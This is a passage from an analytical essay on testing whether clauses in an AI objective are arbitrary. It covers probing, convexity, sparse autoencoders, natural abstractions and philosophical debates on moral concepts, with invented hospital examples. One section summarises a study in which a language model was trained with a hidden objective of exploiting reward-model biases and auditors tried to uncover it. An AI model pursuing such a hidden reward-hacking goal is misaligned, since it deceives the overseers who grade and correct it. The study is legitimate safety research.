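where $x$ stands for the representations, $y$ for the labels, $t_i$ for the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probabilities from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A category that matches the model's own takes few bits because the probe finds the pattern early.

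The following invented figures compare two clauses over 800 patients, with two possible labels for each patient.

| Patients | Bits per label, compact category | Bits per label, scattered category |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1 | 1 |
| 51–100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 401–800 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **135 bits** | **490 bits** |

With no learning at all, the labels would take 800 bits. The scattered category still saves some bits because the probe gradually memorises it.

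Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the random tags took 302,000 bits to transmit and the real ones only 173,000. On the next layer the gap was wider, with 515,000 bits for the random tags and 96,000 for the real ones. Code length also stayed stable across ten probe designs, while accuracy varied. Another version of the measure, which counts the bits in the probe's weights directly, gave much the same results.

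This is two-part description length again, except that the receiver already has the model's representations. The change could shorten the description of the hospital's justified exception. However long the definitions of "competent" and "futile" are, a model that has already learned both ideas may need only a few dozen examples to pick out the patients the exception covers. It would probably need even fewer to pick out the Swiss patients.

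*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) takes a related approach. It scores each concept by how well a simple probe predicts it, then connects the concepts in a graph that shows how strongly they interact. The strength of a connection can't exceed the score of either concept. Such a graph could show whether a clause joins conditions that a model treats as related. However, refusal and futility might well be unrelated, and the clause would still need both.

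### Convex regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts correspond to convex regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. According to *The Conceptual VAE* (2022), his reasons include how people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions.

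Grue shows the appeal of the idea. On a graph with hue on one axis and the date of first observation on the other, grue consists of a green patch before 2030 and a blue patch from 2030 on. A line from a green stone first seen in 2028 to a blue stone first seen in 2060 soon leaves the grue region. The point a tenth of the way along represents an almost pure green stone first seen in 2031, which isn't grue.

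Words for quantities can also be convex. "Between three and seven" is convex, while "fewer than three or more than seven" is not. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes experiments in which convex quantity words were harder to learn than those that work in one direction only, such as "at least three", but easier than others that departed further from this one-directional pattern.

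In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) developed two measures of convexity in a network. For Euclidean convexity, they took pairs of inputs that the network put in the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between their representations, and ran each point through the remaining layers. The score is the proportion of points that ended up in that class. Because a network's data may lie on a curved surface, they also measured graph convexity. They linked each representation to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class, and counted how many steps stayed inside the class.

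The tests covered networks for images, speech, text, movement data and pictures of blood cells. Randomly assigned classes got a graph convexity score of about $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and every network scored significantly higher than that. Training a network for a specific task generally raised its scores. The network also tended to be better at recognising classes that were more convex before this training, but the correlations were weak, at 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Squared, these correlations mean that convexity accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

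Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, reports on the version of this work published in *Nature Communications*. Its lead researcher, Lars Kai Hansen, suggested that convexity might be a fundamental property that emerges as machines learn. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision models correlates with how closely the models match human behavioural data. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) treats the visual concepts in the vision model DINO as convex regions organised around extreme examples, much as Gärdenfors organised concepts around prototypes.

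A convexity test can give opposite results for the same clause, depending on which patients the reviewer looks at. Tětková and colleagues point out that joining two convex regions with "and" always gives another convex region, while joining them with "or" may not. For the patients who don't get beds, "Tuesday and after 1 January 2030" could therefore pass, while "informed refusal or futility" could fail. The results reverse for the patients who still get beds. Under the justified exception, these patients have not refused *and* can benefit. Under the Tuesday clause, their requests came on another day *or* before the cutoff.

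| Clause | Excluded patients form a convex region | Admitted patients form a convex region |
|---|---|---|
| Informed refusal, or futility | No | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | Yes | No |

The table assumes that the model encodes each condition, such as informed refusal, on one side of a flat boundary. The answer for nationality is uncertain because a point between two admitted nationalities may fall in the excluded one.

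Measuring the admitted patients gets nearly every clause right, while measuring the excluded patients gets every clause wrong. But always measuring the admitted side isn't a reliable rule, because if the hospital admitted *only* Swiss patients, the admitted group would be the convex one. The reviewer would have to choose a side before measuring, with no geometric basis for the choice.

The choice of layer matters too. Tětková and colleagues prove that a classifier's regions in its last layer are convex whatever the classes are, so a network trained to recognise grue would have a convex grue region there.

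### Features found without labels

A probe can only test for a category that someone has already named. *Asking without Telling* (2020) tried to find a model's own categories without naming them first. It trained a classifier on a yes-or-no question but required the classifier to reach each answer through unnamed subclasses. With representations from ELMo and BERT, the subclasses included familiar categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person, and a division between large and small numbers that was not among the standard labels.

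Sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also used to find the concepts behind human preferences, now do this on a much larger scale. Each representation becomes a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a long learned list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0, \text{ with most } f_i = 0.$$

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and either penalises or limits the number of active features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "medical refusals".

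To test a clause, a reviewer would compare the patients it covers with the patients that activate each feature. If a clause covers 100 patients and a feature is active for 90, 80 of them covered by the clause, the overlap is $2 \times 80/(100 + 90)$, or 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewer would flag a clause that no feature or small group of features matches. But an autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, so the highest overlap for a clause that covers five patients could be large by chance. The reviewer should therefore compare it with the highest overlap for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

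A random baseline can also show that a score is misleading. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared the features of trained sparse autoencoders with human-labelled concepts in pictures. Random autoencoders consistently scored higher than trained ones on one measure, coverage. The paper's explanation is that random features spread over more of the space, while trained ones gather around meaningful directions. A reviewer who relied on coverage alone would wrongly conclude that random autoencoders matched the human concepts better than trained ones did.

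### Why different learners might share categories

All these scores depend on the model that supplies the categories. This would matter less if different learners tended to learn the same ones. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that they do, because the environment favours certain summaries (whether human values are among them is a separate dispute). *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee one learner's category has a counterpart in another's.

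A latent variable is one that a learner infers instead of observing directly. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two parts of the data, such as two separate chunks of gas in a sealed container, and $\Lambda$ is a latent variable. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, the two parts are independent, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
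- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so the remaining uncertainty $H(\Lambda \mid X_j)$ is zero, or at most some small number of bits.

The temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer reading from either chunk gives the temperature, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one chunk's molecules by examining the other's.

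Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different latent variables. Bob's variable must also meet the mediation condition, which means it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, each part determines its value, so that value is among the things the parts have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it too. But Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if each part determines hers on its own. Among variables that meet the mediation condition, natural latents are therefore the only ones with this guarantee.

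The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then repeats the process. The two medians usually agree. Given the second batch of flips, about 0.058 bits of uncertainty remain about the first median. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

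Suppose a hospital patient's passport and insurance record both show their nationality and have nothing else in common. Nationality is then a natural latent, and any learner that explains why the documents agree must represent it in some form. Both documents also reveal whether the patient is Swiss, but that distinction doesn't meet the mediation condition, because a non-Swiss patient's documents still agree on some other country. Bob can still work out whether the patient is Swiss from whatever he uses for nationality. Similarly, if two forms carry the same filing date, he can work out whether the Tuesday clause applies.

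The theorem therefore gives less support to the third measure than it first seems to. It guarantees that Bob can express Alice's category, but it doesn't limit how complicated the translation is. Grue, for example, is a well-defined function of colour and date. The measure needs short translations, because a linear probe or a small set of features can only find simple ones.

Part of the mathematics is very recent. The strict redundancy condition excludes variables that the data only partly determine. A looser version requires only that each of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\Lambda$ mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* noted that this version is fairly easy to test for in data, and claimed that wherever it holds, a strict natural latent also exists. The online edition of *Natural Latents* later added that the proof of this claim had a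 fatal flaw. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result.

Whether real networks converge is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence for convergence that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers can merge parts of different networks. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence, and for the idea that networks encode concepts as directions, as suggestive but partial. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two simplified networks with only linear operations, of different sizes and trained on different data, end up with the same representations apart from a rotation. Most equally good solutions lack this property, so the training method must be selecting for it. The proof also suggests at least six ways convergence can fail.

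Data alone can't make two learners agree about cases they haven't seen. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in that range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, including the obvious guess that every number maps to itself, and equal shares of them give each possible answer for 0. Two learners that agree on 0 must therefore share some preference among those functions. Similarly, if networks and people form the same categories, part of the reason must be that they favour similar patterns to begin with.

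### A hidden objective with many exceptions

Whether a distinction looks arbitrary can depend heavily on which model supplies the categories, as an experiment at Anthropic shows. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a strange objective. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and to Python code with unconventionally styled variable names. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of these biases. The model exploited the other five too, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than a list of separate habits.

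Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they uncovered the objective using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed to find the objective. There were only four teams, and the three that succeeded all had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which kind of access mattered most. The hidden objective may also have been unusually easy to find, since the training documents described it in words.

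A specification of this objective might need 52 clauses, covering cases that have little in common in an ordinary language model's categories. A probe on that model would have to learn unrelated topics such as chocolate and variable names piece by piece, so the online code would be long. The trained model groups all the cases together as things that reward models score highly. A reviewer who used the ordinary model's categories would therefore flag the list, but might pass it using the trained model's.

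The shorter description leaves out information that has to be stored elsewhere, just as a clause that refers to a list of names leaves out the names. The trained model still has to store the 52 biases in its weights.

It helps a reviewer to look for a common source before judging scattered exceptions one at a time. The accepted exceptions in the queue study seemed to share a respectable source, while the 52 habits came from the idea of pleasing a faulty grader. Finding the source made both lists easier to understand and predict. It also let people evaluate the sources themselves, and they judged the two differently.

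### Encoded, used and justified

A successful probe shows that a model's representations contain a distinction, but the model may never use it. A language model's representations might encode whether a patient record uses British or American spelling, even if the spelling never affects the model's advice. To check whether the model uses a distinction, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the part of a representation that encodes nationality and seeing whether the recommended bed allocation changes. This would be a good way to find the nationality clause in a learned reward model, but it would find the exception for informed refusal in the same way, so it wouldn't show which of the two is arbitrary.

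A model trained on biased text will have learned biased categories, so a distinction the model uses can still be unjustified. Suppose that for decades hospital staff described patients from one minority as "difficult" more often than others who behaved the same way. A model trained on their notes might group those patients with people who actually ignore medical advice. A clause that gave "difficult" patients lower priority would then match a compact category and pass every test in this section. Checking more models wouldn't help much if they all learned from similar notes.

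Even the narrower question of how well a model encodes a distinction can have different answers depending on the measure. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe predict real and random tags alike. Voita and Titov similarly found that the real tags took fewer bits on the first layer, but the gap between real and random tags was larger on the second. Tětková and colleagues' two convexity scores had a correlation of only 0.57.

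A developer who wanted a clause to pass could therefore try different models, layers and scores until it did. To prevent this, a reviewer could fix all three before seeing any results and set the threshold using ordinary clauses of known quality. To choose those clauses, someone would have to decide which distinctions are justified.

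## The objection that values are themselves unnatural categories

Clauses of known quality can set a useful threshold only if justified clauses tend to score better than arbitrary ones. There is a serious argument that the opposite is true of the most important clauses. If concepts like harm, consent and cruelty have irregular boundaries, a good objective will contain many clauses that are long, look contrived in a neutral vocabulary and are hard for a probe to learn. The measures would then flag these clauses even though they protect people.

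### Lethal poisons and dangerous ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argues for this with the example of poisons. Nobody could tell by looking at hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water which of them are poisons, because the difference is in what they do to a person who swallows them. Poisons may have little else in common, but "poison" is still a legitimate category because there is a simple test for it, which is to give someone the substance and see whether they die.

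One poison destroys a kidney, which people can live without, so we call it dangerous but not lethal. Another destroys most of the brain, leaving just enough for the body to keep breathing while a hospital feeds it, and we call it lethal. Both destroy an organ, but Yudkowsky argues that we label them differently because we care much more about the brain. We want "lethal" to group together the outcomes we most need to avoid, so that anyone forced to choose will take the kidney poison. Sorting the poisons into red and green would be a much more compact distinction, but it would not help anyone choose.

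Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. Such a category need not be gerrymandered. A patient who has lost most of their brain will never speak or recognise anyone again, so whether a poison causes that damage predicts a great deal about the patient, and a probe could probably find the distinction easily in a model trained on medical notes. Our values determine which boundary we call death, but that boundary is still fairly simple.

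Cases near the boundary support Yudkowsky better. Suppose a poison turns most of Terry's cerebral cortex to fluid, but her body still breathes. Someone might say that she is a person because she has human DNA, or that she isn't one because she can't recognise herself in a mirror. Both tests are short and easy to run, but neither settles whether turning off her life support would be murder, because people would first have to agree that DNA or self-recognition is what matters. A reviewer who preferred the simpler test would be taking a side in that argument without noticing.

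According to Yudkowsky, the most unnatural categories are usually the things we value for their own sake. A person with electrodes permanently stimulating their pleasure centre resembles a happy person in many ways, but many people would deny that this is true happiness. By "true happiness" they mean roughly the kind worth having, so their category excludes a case that looks very similar to the ones it includes.

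### Whether values have a short description

Unlike the poison example, Yudkowsky's complexity-of-value thesis includes a claim about length. Yudkowsky argues that for an AI to do the right thing without learning anything more from people, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information. He starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

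A little more freedom often makes people happier, but this doesn't justify shortening the list by treating freedom as valuable only for that reason. A very powerful system that optimized only for happiness would produce more of it by creating a huge number of brains and setting each one to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all.

The individual items are hard to specify too. Yudkowsky imagines explaining worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. The developers have to explain that friends should be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. Each answer adds a requirement the earlier ones did not imply.

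He also gives a general reason to doubt that a clever principle could generate all these answers. A string of 1,000 bytes contains 8,000 bits, and fewer than $2^{7921}$ descriptions are 990 bytes or shorter, so the fraction of such strings that anyone could compress to 990 bytes is less than

$$\frac{2^{7921}}{2^{8000}} = 2^{-79},$$

or about one in $6 \times 10^{23}$. (Yudkowsky's own figure, fewer than one in 1,024, is true but far too cautious.)

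However, this calculation applies to strings picked at random, which human values are not. The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a short program can print them. Yudkowsky allows that a small program might in principle pick out value by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. He rules this out because it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. The Kolmogorov complexity of human values could therefore be low even if every description a developer could use is long. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without settling some questions in metaethics.

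Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile. If 1,000 bytes specify it exactly, an AI with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it. The missing part might be the requirement that someone be conscious to experience the good life. If he is right, deleting clauses from an objective because they are long would be very dangerous.

But the same example shows that an objective can be complex even if its clauses are short. "Only if someone is conscious of it" is a short clause, and an objective could contain hundreds like it. The measures score one clause at a time, so most of these might pass. The objection therefore depends on whether words like "conscious" and "cruel" are hard to spell out, which philosophers have debated for decades.

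### Cruelty, kindness and tact

John McDowell suggests that if we listed everything a moral term applies to, describing each item in non-moral words, there might be no way to say in those same words what the items have in common. Philosophers call such a term shapeless. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Margaret Little's example of cruelty, which can consist of kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap also hurts, but it isn't cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, it can be kind to refuse a child chocolate because of her teeth, but kinder to share it if someone has just hurt her feelings.

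This is compatible with supervenience, the widely accepted principle that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Supervenience guarantees that a complete list of cases could separate the cruel acts from the rest, but not that anything much shorter could. A learner who had only non-moral descriptions might use pain as a rough guide to cruelty, but would need extra bits to encode exceptions such as spinal taps and forgotten invitations, which can hurt without being cruel.

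Cruelty and kindness are thick concepts, which both describe an act and evaluate it, unlike thin ones such as good and wrong. A developer might hope to split a thick concept into a factual part and a positive or negative verdict. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that anyone who wants to spell out thick concepts naturally assumes this is possible. For "tactful", the factual part might be "shows concern for other people's feelings".

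Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* why this might fail. It can be tactful to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to yourself, or even to rudely interrupt someone who is about to make an embarrassing mistake. A rough description such as "to do with other people's feelings" might fit all these acts, but it also fits many tactless ones.

A common argument against splitting thick concepts is that an outsider who didn't share a community's values could never learn to apply its thick terms just by watching. Roberts shows that this doesn't rule out every way of splitting them. There might be a fixed set of non-moral features that makes acts tactful, even if they aren't part of the word's meaning and are very hard for people to detect without sharing the community's outlook. A machine with enough data might then learn to apply the word even though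 a human outsider couldn't. If "tactful" is shapeless, no such features exist, so more data wouldn't help. Roberts accepts that nobody has proved whether moral concepts are shapeless.

Jonathan Dancy and other particularists go further and doubt that morality consists of principles at all. Their main motivation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions of their own. The hospital's clause about refusal shows this pattern. A patient's refusal counts unless a relative forced it, but even a forced refusal counts if the patient had written down the same wish years before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible version of the view treats moral principles as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need.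 A developer who agreed might write few clauses and leave most decisions to a model's judgement. A reviewer would then have little text to measure, because the distinctions would be in the model.

### Whether learning a word requires a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024, first published in 2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness. They begin with an example of how non-moral facts change our verdicts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that this was wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. When we discover that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict.

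*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out and criticises the main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They argue that people learn a word like "right" from a finite number of examples but can apply it to new cases, and that the best explanation is that they have picked up a pattern in the examples. The pattern doesn't have to be a single feature. Chess and tennis both have a winner, and tennis and playing catch both use a ball, so "has a winner or uses a ball" covers all three, although neither feature does on its own. Jackson, Pettit and Smith allow that the pattern for a moral word might be enormously complex.

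Tsu first asks how anyone could learn a pattern that complex. If the pattern were simple enough to learn, it would be puzzling that nobody has convincingly stated one, even for "game". Psychology offers another explanation of how we use words. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical examples rather than look for something all birds share. John Horty's work suggests that people reason with defaults. For example, we assume that a bird named Tweety can fly until we learn that it is a penguin.

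These are good reasons to doubt that all right acts have one thing in common, but they do not show that "right" has no compact description. A programmer could write "find the most similar typical example" or "apply the default unless a listed exception holds". The first rule would need stored examples and the second would need stored exceptions, but either could still be much shorter than a list of every case.

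Tsu's last explanation, which comes from McDowell, is more of a problem for the measures. People may apply a moral word consistently because they share a way of life, with similar interests, feelings and ideas about what matters. Tsu's example is an elderly man who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety, while someone from another culture might watch several performances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why the term applies. A description an outsider could use might have to include much of the culture, which would make it very long.

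Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that if right acts formed a jumble at the non-moral level, our use of "right" would be arbitrary. When people disagree about morality, they ask one another for relevant differences between cases. Someone who defends abortion has to explain why they oppose infanticide, and someone who objects to contraception as unnatural has to explain why spectacles are acceptable.

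Tsu replies that people can apply a word consistently to very different things. "Jade", for example, refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. This shows that the members of a category can be dissimilar, but not that they can lack a pattern we can state, since "jadeite or nephrite" is only three words. Tsu's stronger reply is that whether two things are similar depends on how we measure similarity, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith don't provide or justify a measure.

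The philosophers disagree about whether moral words follow any non-moral pattern, but a flag depends on whether the pattern is short and tidy, so their dispute matters less to a reviewer. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a pattern exists, it could be a long string of alternatives joined by "or", which would do badly on all three measures.

### Whether moral words are special

Väyrynen doubts that this has much to do with morality. Nobody has a good definition of "horse" or "red" in independent terms, and it is hard to say what painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain. Biologists' categories for body parts may have no neat molecular pattern, because a part can develop normally without a particular gene if other genes take over its role. Dancy suggested that the problem affects a wider class of words that reflect human interests, such as "funny" and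 "tasty", but Väyrynen thinks it is more general still. If "cruel" has no equivalent that avoids the idea of cruelty, that might just be because most words have no such equivalent.

This partly defends the measures. A clause about horses would also be extremely long in the vocabulary of physics, so a high score for a clause about cruelty wouldn't show that the measure was biased against morality. But no reviewer would make developers define "horse" in terms of particles instead of accepting it as a basic word, and reviewers would need a reason to treat "cruel" differently.

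### Whether an AI would learn human values

The third measure may avoid much of the problem, because it takes its categories from a trained model. A language model isn't an outsider in Roberts's sense, since it has read millions of uses of words like "cruel" by people who shared the relevant outlook. One could test McDowell's idea by training a model on text without moral words and probing it for cruelty. If a simple probe succeeded after a few examples, cruelty would have a non-moral shape.

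The more general question is whether human values are among Wentworth's natural abstractions, the categories that very different learners would all arrive at. Wentworth is fairly optimistic that advanced AIs will share many of our concepts, and hopes researchers could find those concepts inside an AI and use them to direct it.

In a 2024 exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would probably share some of our concepts, such as "electron". He expected larger differences in concepts about actions, and much larger ones in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that draws them. For example, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI might sort problems by which of seven methods work on them and have no general notion of ease. Yudkowsky thinks that human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct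 it, are also heavily reflective.

Wentworth replied about a year and a half later that an AI would obviously not use "easy to understand" in the way people do, but might still need the concept to predict people, since what they find easy affects what they do. He also questioned whether corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky describes it by asking how an AI that knew it was prone to mistakes would want to build another AI. That question is very reflective, but the resulting behaviour might have a simpler description that doesn't mention the AI's own mind.

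Another participant in the discussion suggested that any system that predicts people well will probably represent their values, because assuming that people pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. Representing these values wouldn't make the system share them, so this does little to address worries about what an AI will want. It could still be enough for a flag, which only requires a probe to find the category. However, the system would also need to represent both what people say they value and what they actually pursue, which often differ. A clause might match only one of these, and a high score wouldn't show which one the hospital should respect.

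Another argument for optimism is that people can only care about things they can comprehend, at least in principle. If we ranked every variable in the world by how easily people can understand or influence it, the ones they care about would come near the top. Human concepts would then have fairly simple definitions even if other minds didn't share them.

Food is the obvious counterexample, since people improved their cooking for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or how the brain produces taste. A defender can answer that respecting people's values rarely requires understanding these mechanisms, as an AI can know not to interfere with anyone's brain without having a theory of taste. But philosophers have tried for millennia to explain human values simply, with no sign of agreement. The argument also seems to confuse recognising something with being able to define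 it. Most people can recognise a sarcastic remark, but few could write a program to do it. Human values may be simple for a human brain to work with and still require a very long description in any code that doesn't already contain human concepts.

### Where the false alarms would fall

These arguments suggest that false alarms would be concentrated among clauses that use moral concepts, though they don't show that every such clause would score badly. An overall error rate would hide this concentration.

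In the imaginary specification with 200 clauses, a measure wrongly flagged 38 of the 190 justified clauses. If 40 of the 190 depend on concepts such as consent, dignity or cruelty, and the measure flags 60% of these but only about 9% of the rest, then 24 of the false alarms concern moral concepts and 14 concern everything else. Nearly two-thirds of the false alarms would then fall on the clauses that are most important to keep. If developers deleted one in 12 of the 24, they would remove two of these protections.

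Reviewers might also get used to seeing consent clauses on the list and start approving them automatically. They could then miss a bad one, such as a clause that treats silence as consent.

### Adding "consent" to the vocabulary

The obvious fix is to let moral terms count as basic, as "horse" and "red" would. No source seems to have tested this on AI objectives, but the small code for the hospital's rules illustrates the effect. The justified exception took 30 bits when it covered refusals by a patient's guardian, so a 25-bit threshold would flag it. Suppose we replace one of the code's 16 features with "consent withheld", which covers any valid refusal by a patient or guardian. The exception becomes "unless consent is withheld or treatment would be futile" and takes 12 bits.

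Suppose another developer adds "disreputable" as a basic term. Without it, they would need 30 bits to exclude patients who are homeless, unemployed, in debt, heavy drinkers or former prisoners.

| Clause | Cost without moral terms | Cost with moral terms |
|---|---|---|
| Consent withheld, or futility | 30 | 12 |
| Disreputable patients | 30 | 6 |
| Nationality | 12 | 12 |
| Tuesday after 1 January 2030 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

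The repair removes a false alarm but causes the measure to miss some prejudices. "Disreputable" is also a thick term, and such terms often carry the outlook of a particular society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives as examples "chaste", which belongs to a certain kind of sexual morality, and "noble", which serves a purpose in a certain kind of honour culture. If a hospital in such a society took its basic terms from everyday moral language, it could state its prejudices very briefly.

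A basic term also has to apply to cases that nobody considered when they chose it. In Yudkowsky's example, developers train an AI on paperclips and on near misses such as staples, and it classifies every test example correctly. It then fills the universe with paperclips the size of molecules, which the developers would have rejected if they had thought of them. A model could similarly learn "consent" from thousands of hospital records, then meet a patient whose software assistant has refused treatment on his behalf, or one who agreed only after hours of conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The clause would take 12 bits however the model decided these cases, so the score would not measure whether the model had learned the right notion of consent.

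A safer rule would make developers define each moral term once and divide the definition's length among the clauses that use it. In the hospital's code, defining "consent withheld" takes 22 bits. If 20 clauses used the term, each would be assigned 1.1 of those bits, so the justified exception would total 13.1 bits. Reviewers could also examine the meaning of "consent" once instead of 20 times. Defining "disreputable" takes 28 bits, and if only one clause used it, that clause would total 34 bits and be flagged. But if a hospital also used "disreputable" to decide waiting times, pain relief and 17 other matters, the clause excluding disreputable patients from beds would total only 7.4 bits.

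## The view that arbitrariness is a missing reason

On the view that arbitrariness is a missing reason, the word "disreputable" makes a clause arbitrary because it marks no relevant difference between patients who need a bed. This holds however few bits the word adds to the clause.

### One condition, two treatments

The best argument for this view is that the same condition can be justified in one clause and arbitrary in another. Switzerland can justifiably let only Swiss citizens vote for its parliament, because they are the members of the state it represents. A hospital has no such reason to consider citizenship when it gives out beds. But the condition "is Swiss" takes the same number of bits in both clauses and has the same history of use, and a probe would find it in the same representation. Any measure that scores only the condition must therefore give both clauses the same score,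 which will be wrong for at least one of them. Scoring the whole clause hardly helps, because "may not vote" and "may not have a bed" are about equally long.

The same is true of the justified exception. The futility of further treatment is a good reason to give a patient's bed to someone else, but a bad reason to withhold pain relief or turn away visitors. Whether a condition is arbitrary therefore depends on how the rule treats the people who meet it.

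Rachels (1998), in *Animals and ethics*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a line of thought on which we may treat animals differently from humans if and only if there are morally relevant differences between them. For example, universities may admit only humans because a monkey couldn't follow the lectures, but that inability has no bearing on whether it is acceptable to hurt the monkey.

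### Race, species and luck

Hare's ban on names is the formal half of this idea, but we must also decide which properties matter. To do this, Hare asked people to imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's characteristics and interests, and say whether they still accepted the rule. To justify his rule, a white clerk who turns away Black patients would have to accept being turned away if he were Black. Most people in his place would not accept this, though Hare's fanatic would.

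Peter Singer, who popularized the comparison between racism and "speciesism" in *Animal Liberation* (1975), starts from the fact that people differ in intelligence, strength and even the capacity to feel pain. If the case for equality depended on such facts, a racist could reject it as soon as someone measured a difference between two groups. Singer therefore treats equality as a moral ideal of giving equal weight to equal interests, no matter who has them. This doesn't require identical treatment, since a pig, for example, has no interest in voting. But a pig does have an interest in not suffering, and Singer calls it speciesist to discount that interest just because it belongs to a pig.

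Someone might defend experiments on monkeys by saying that humans are more intelligent or have more complex relationships. Rachels replies by changing the species while holding these capacities fixed. He asks about humans with severe cognitive disabilities, whose capacities are no greater than the monkey's. Many people would still forbid the experiment on them, so intelligence can't have been the whole reason.

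Lewis's measure would probably rate species as more natural than race. Species is among the more natural categories in biology, while most human genetic variation lies within the groups that people call races. Singer and Rachels would consider this difference irrelevant, because they hold that neither category is in itself a reason to ignore someone's pain.

John Rawls supplied the best-known phrase for this kind of complaint. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he called the distribution of natural talents and social starting points "arbitrary from a moral point of view", since nobody deserves to be born clever or rich. Nobody deserves their nationality at birth either. But Rawls was asking what people deserve, not what is relevant to a decision. Nobody deserves a weak heart, yet it may be an excellent reason to give someone a hospital bed. A reviewer who flagged every undeserved difference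 would remove the severity rule along with the nationality clause.

### Why the worst distinctions are easy to state

All three measures would probably miss a clause that excluded patients of one race, just as they miss the nationality clause. The failure may be systematic, because a prejudice can shape a whole society only if thousands of clerks, landlords and teachers can learn it and apply it quickly. That favours distinctions that can be stated briefly in familiar words, such as "whites only", and these then appear often in the text that models learn from. Brevity, familiar wording and frequency in that text all make the measures less likely to flag a distinction.

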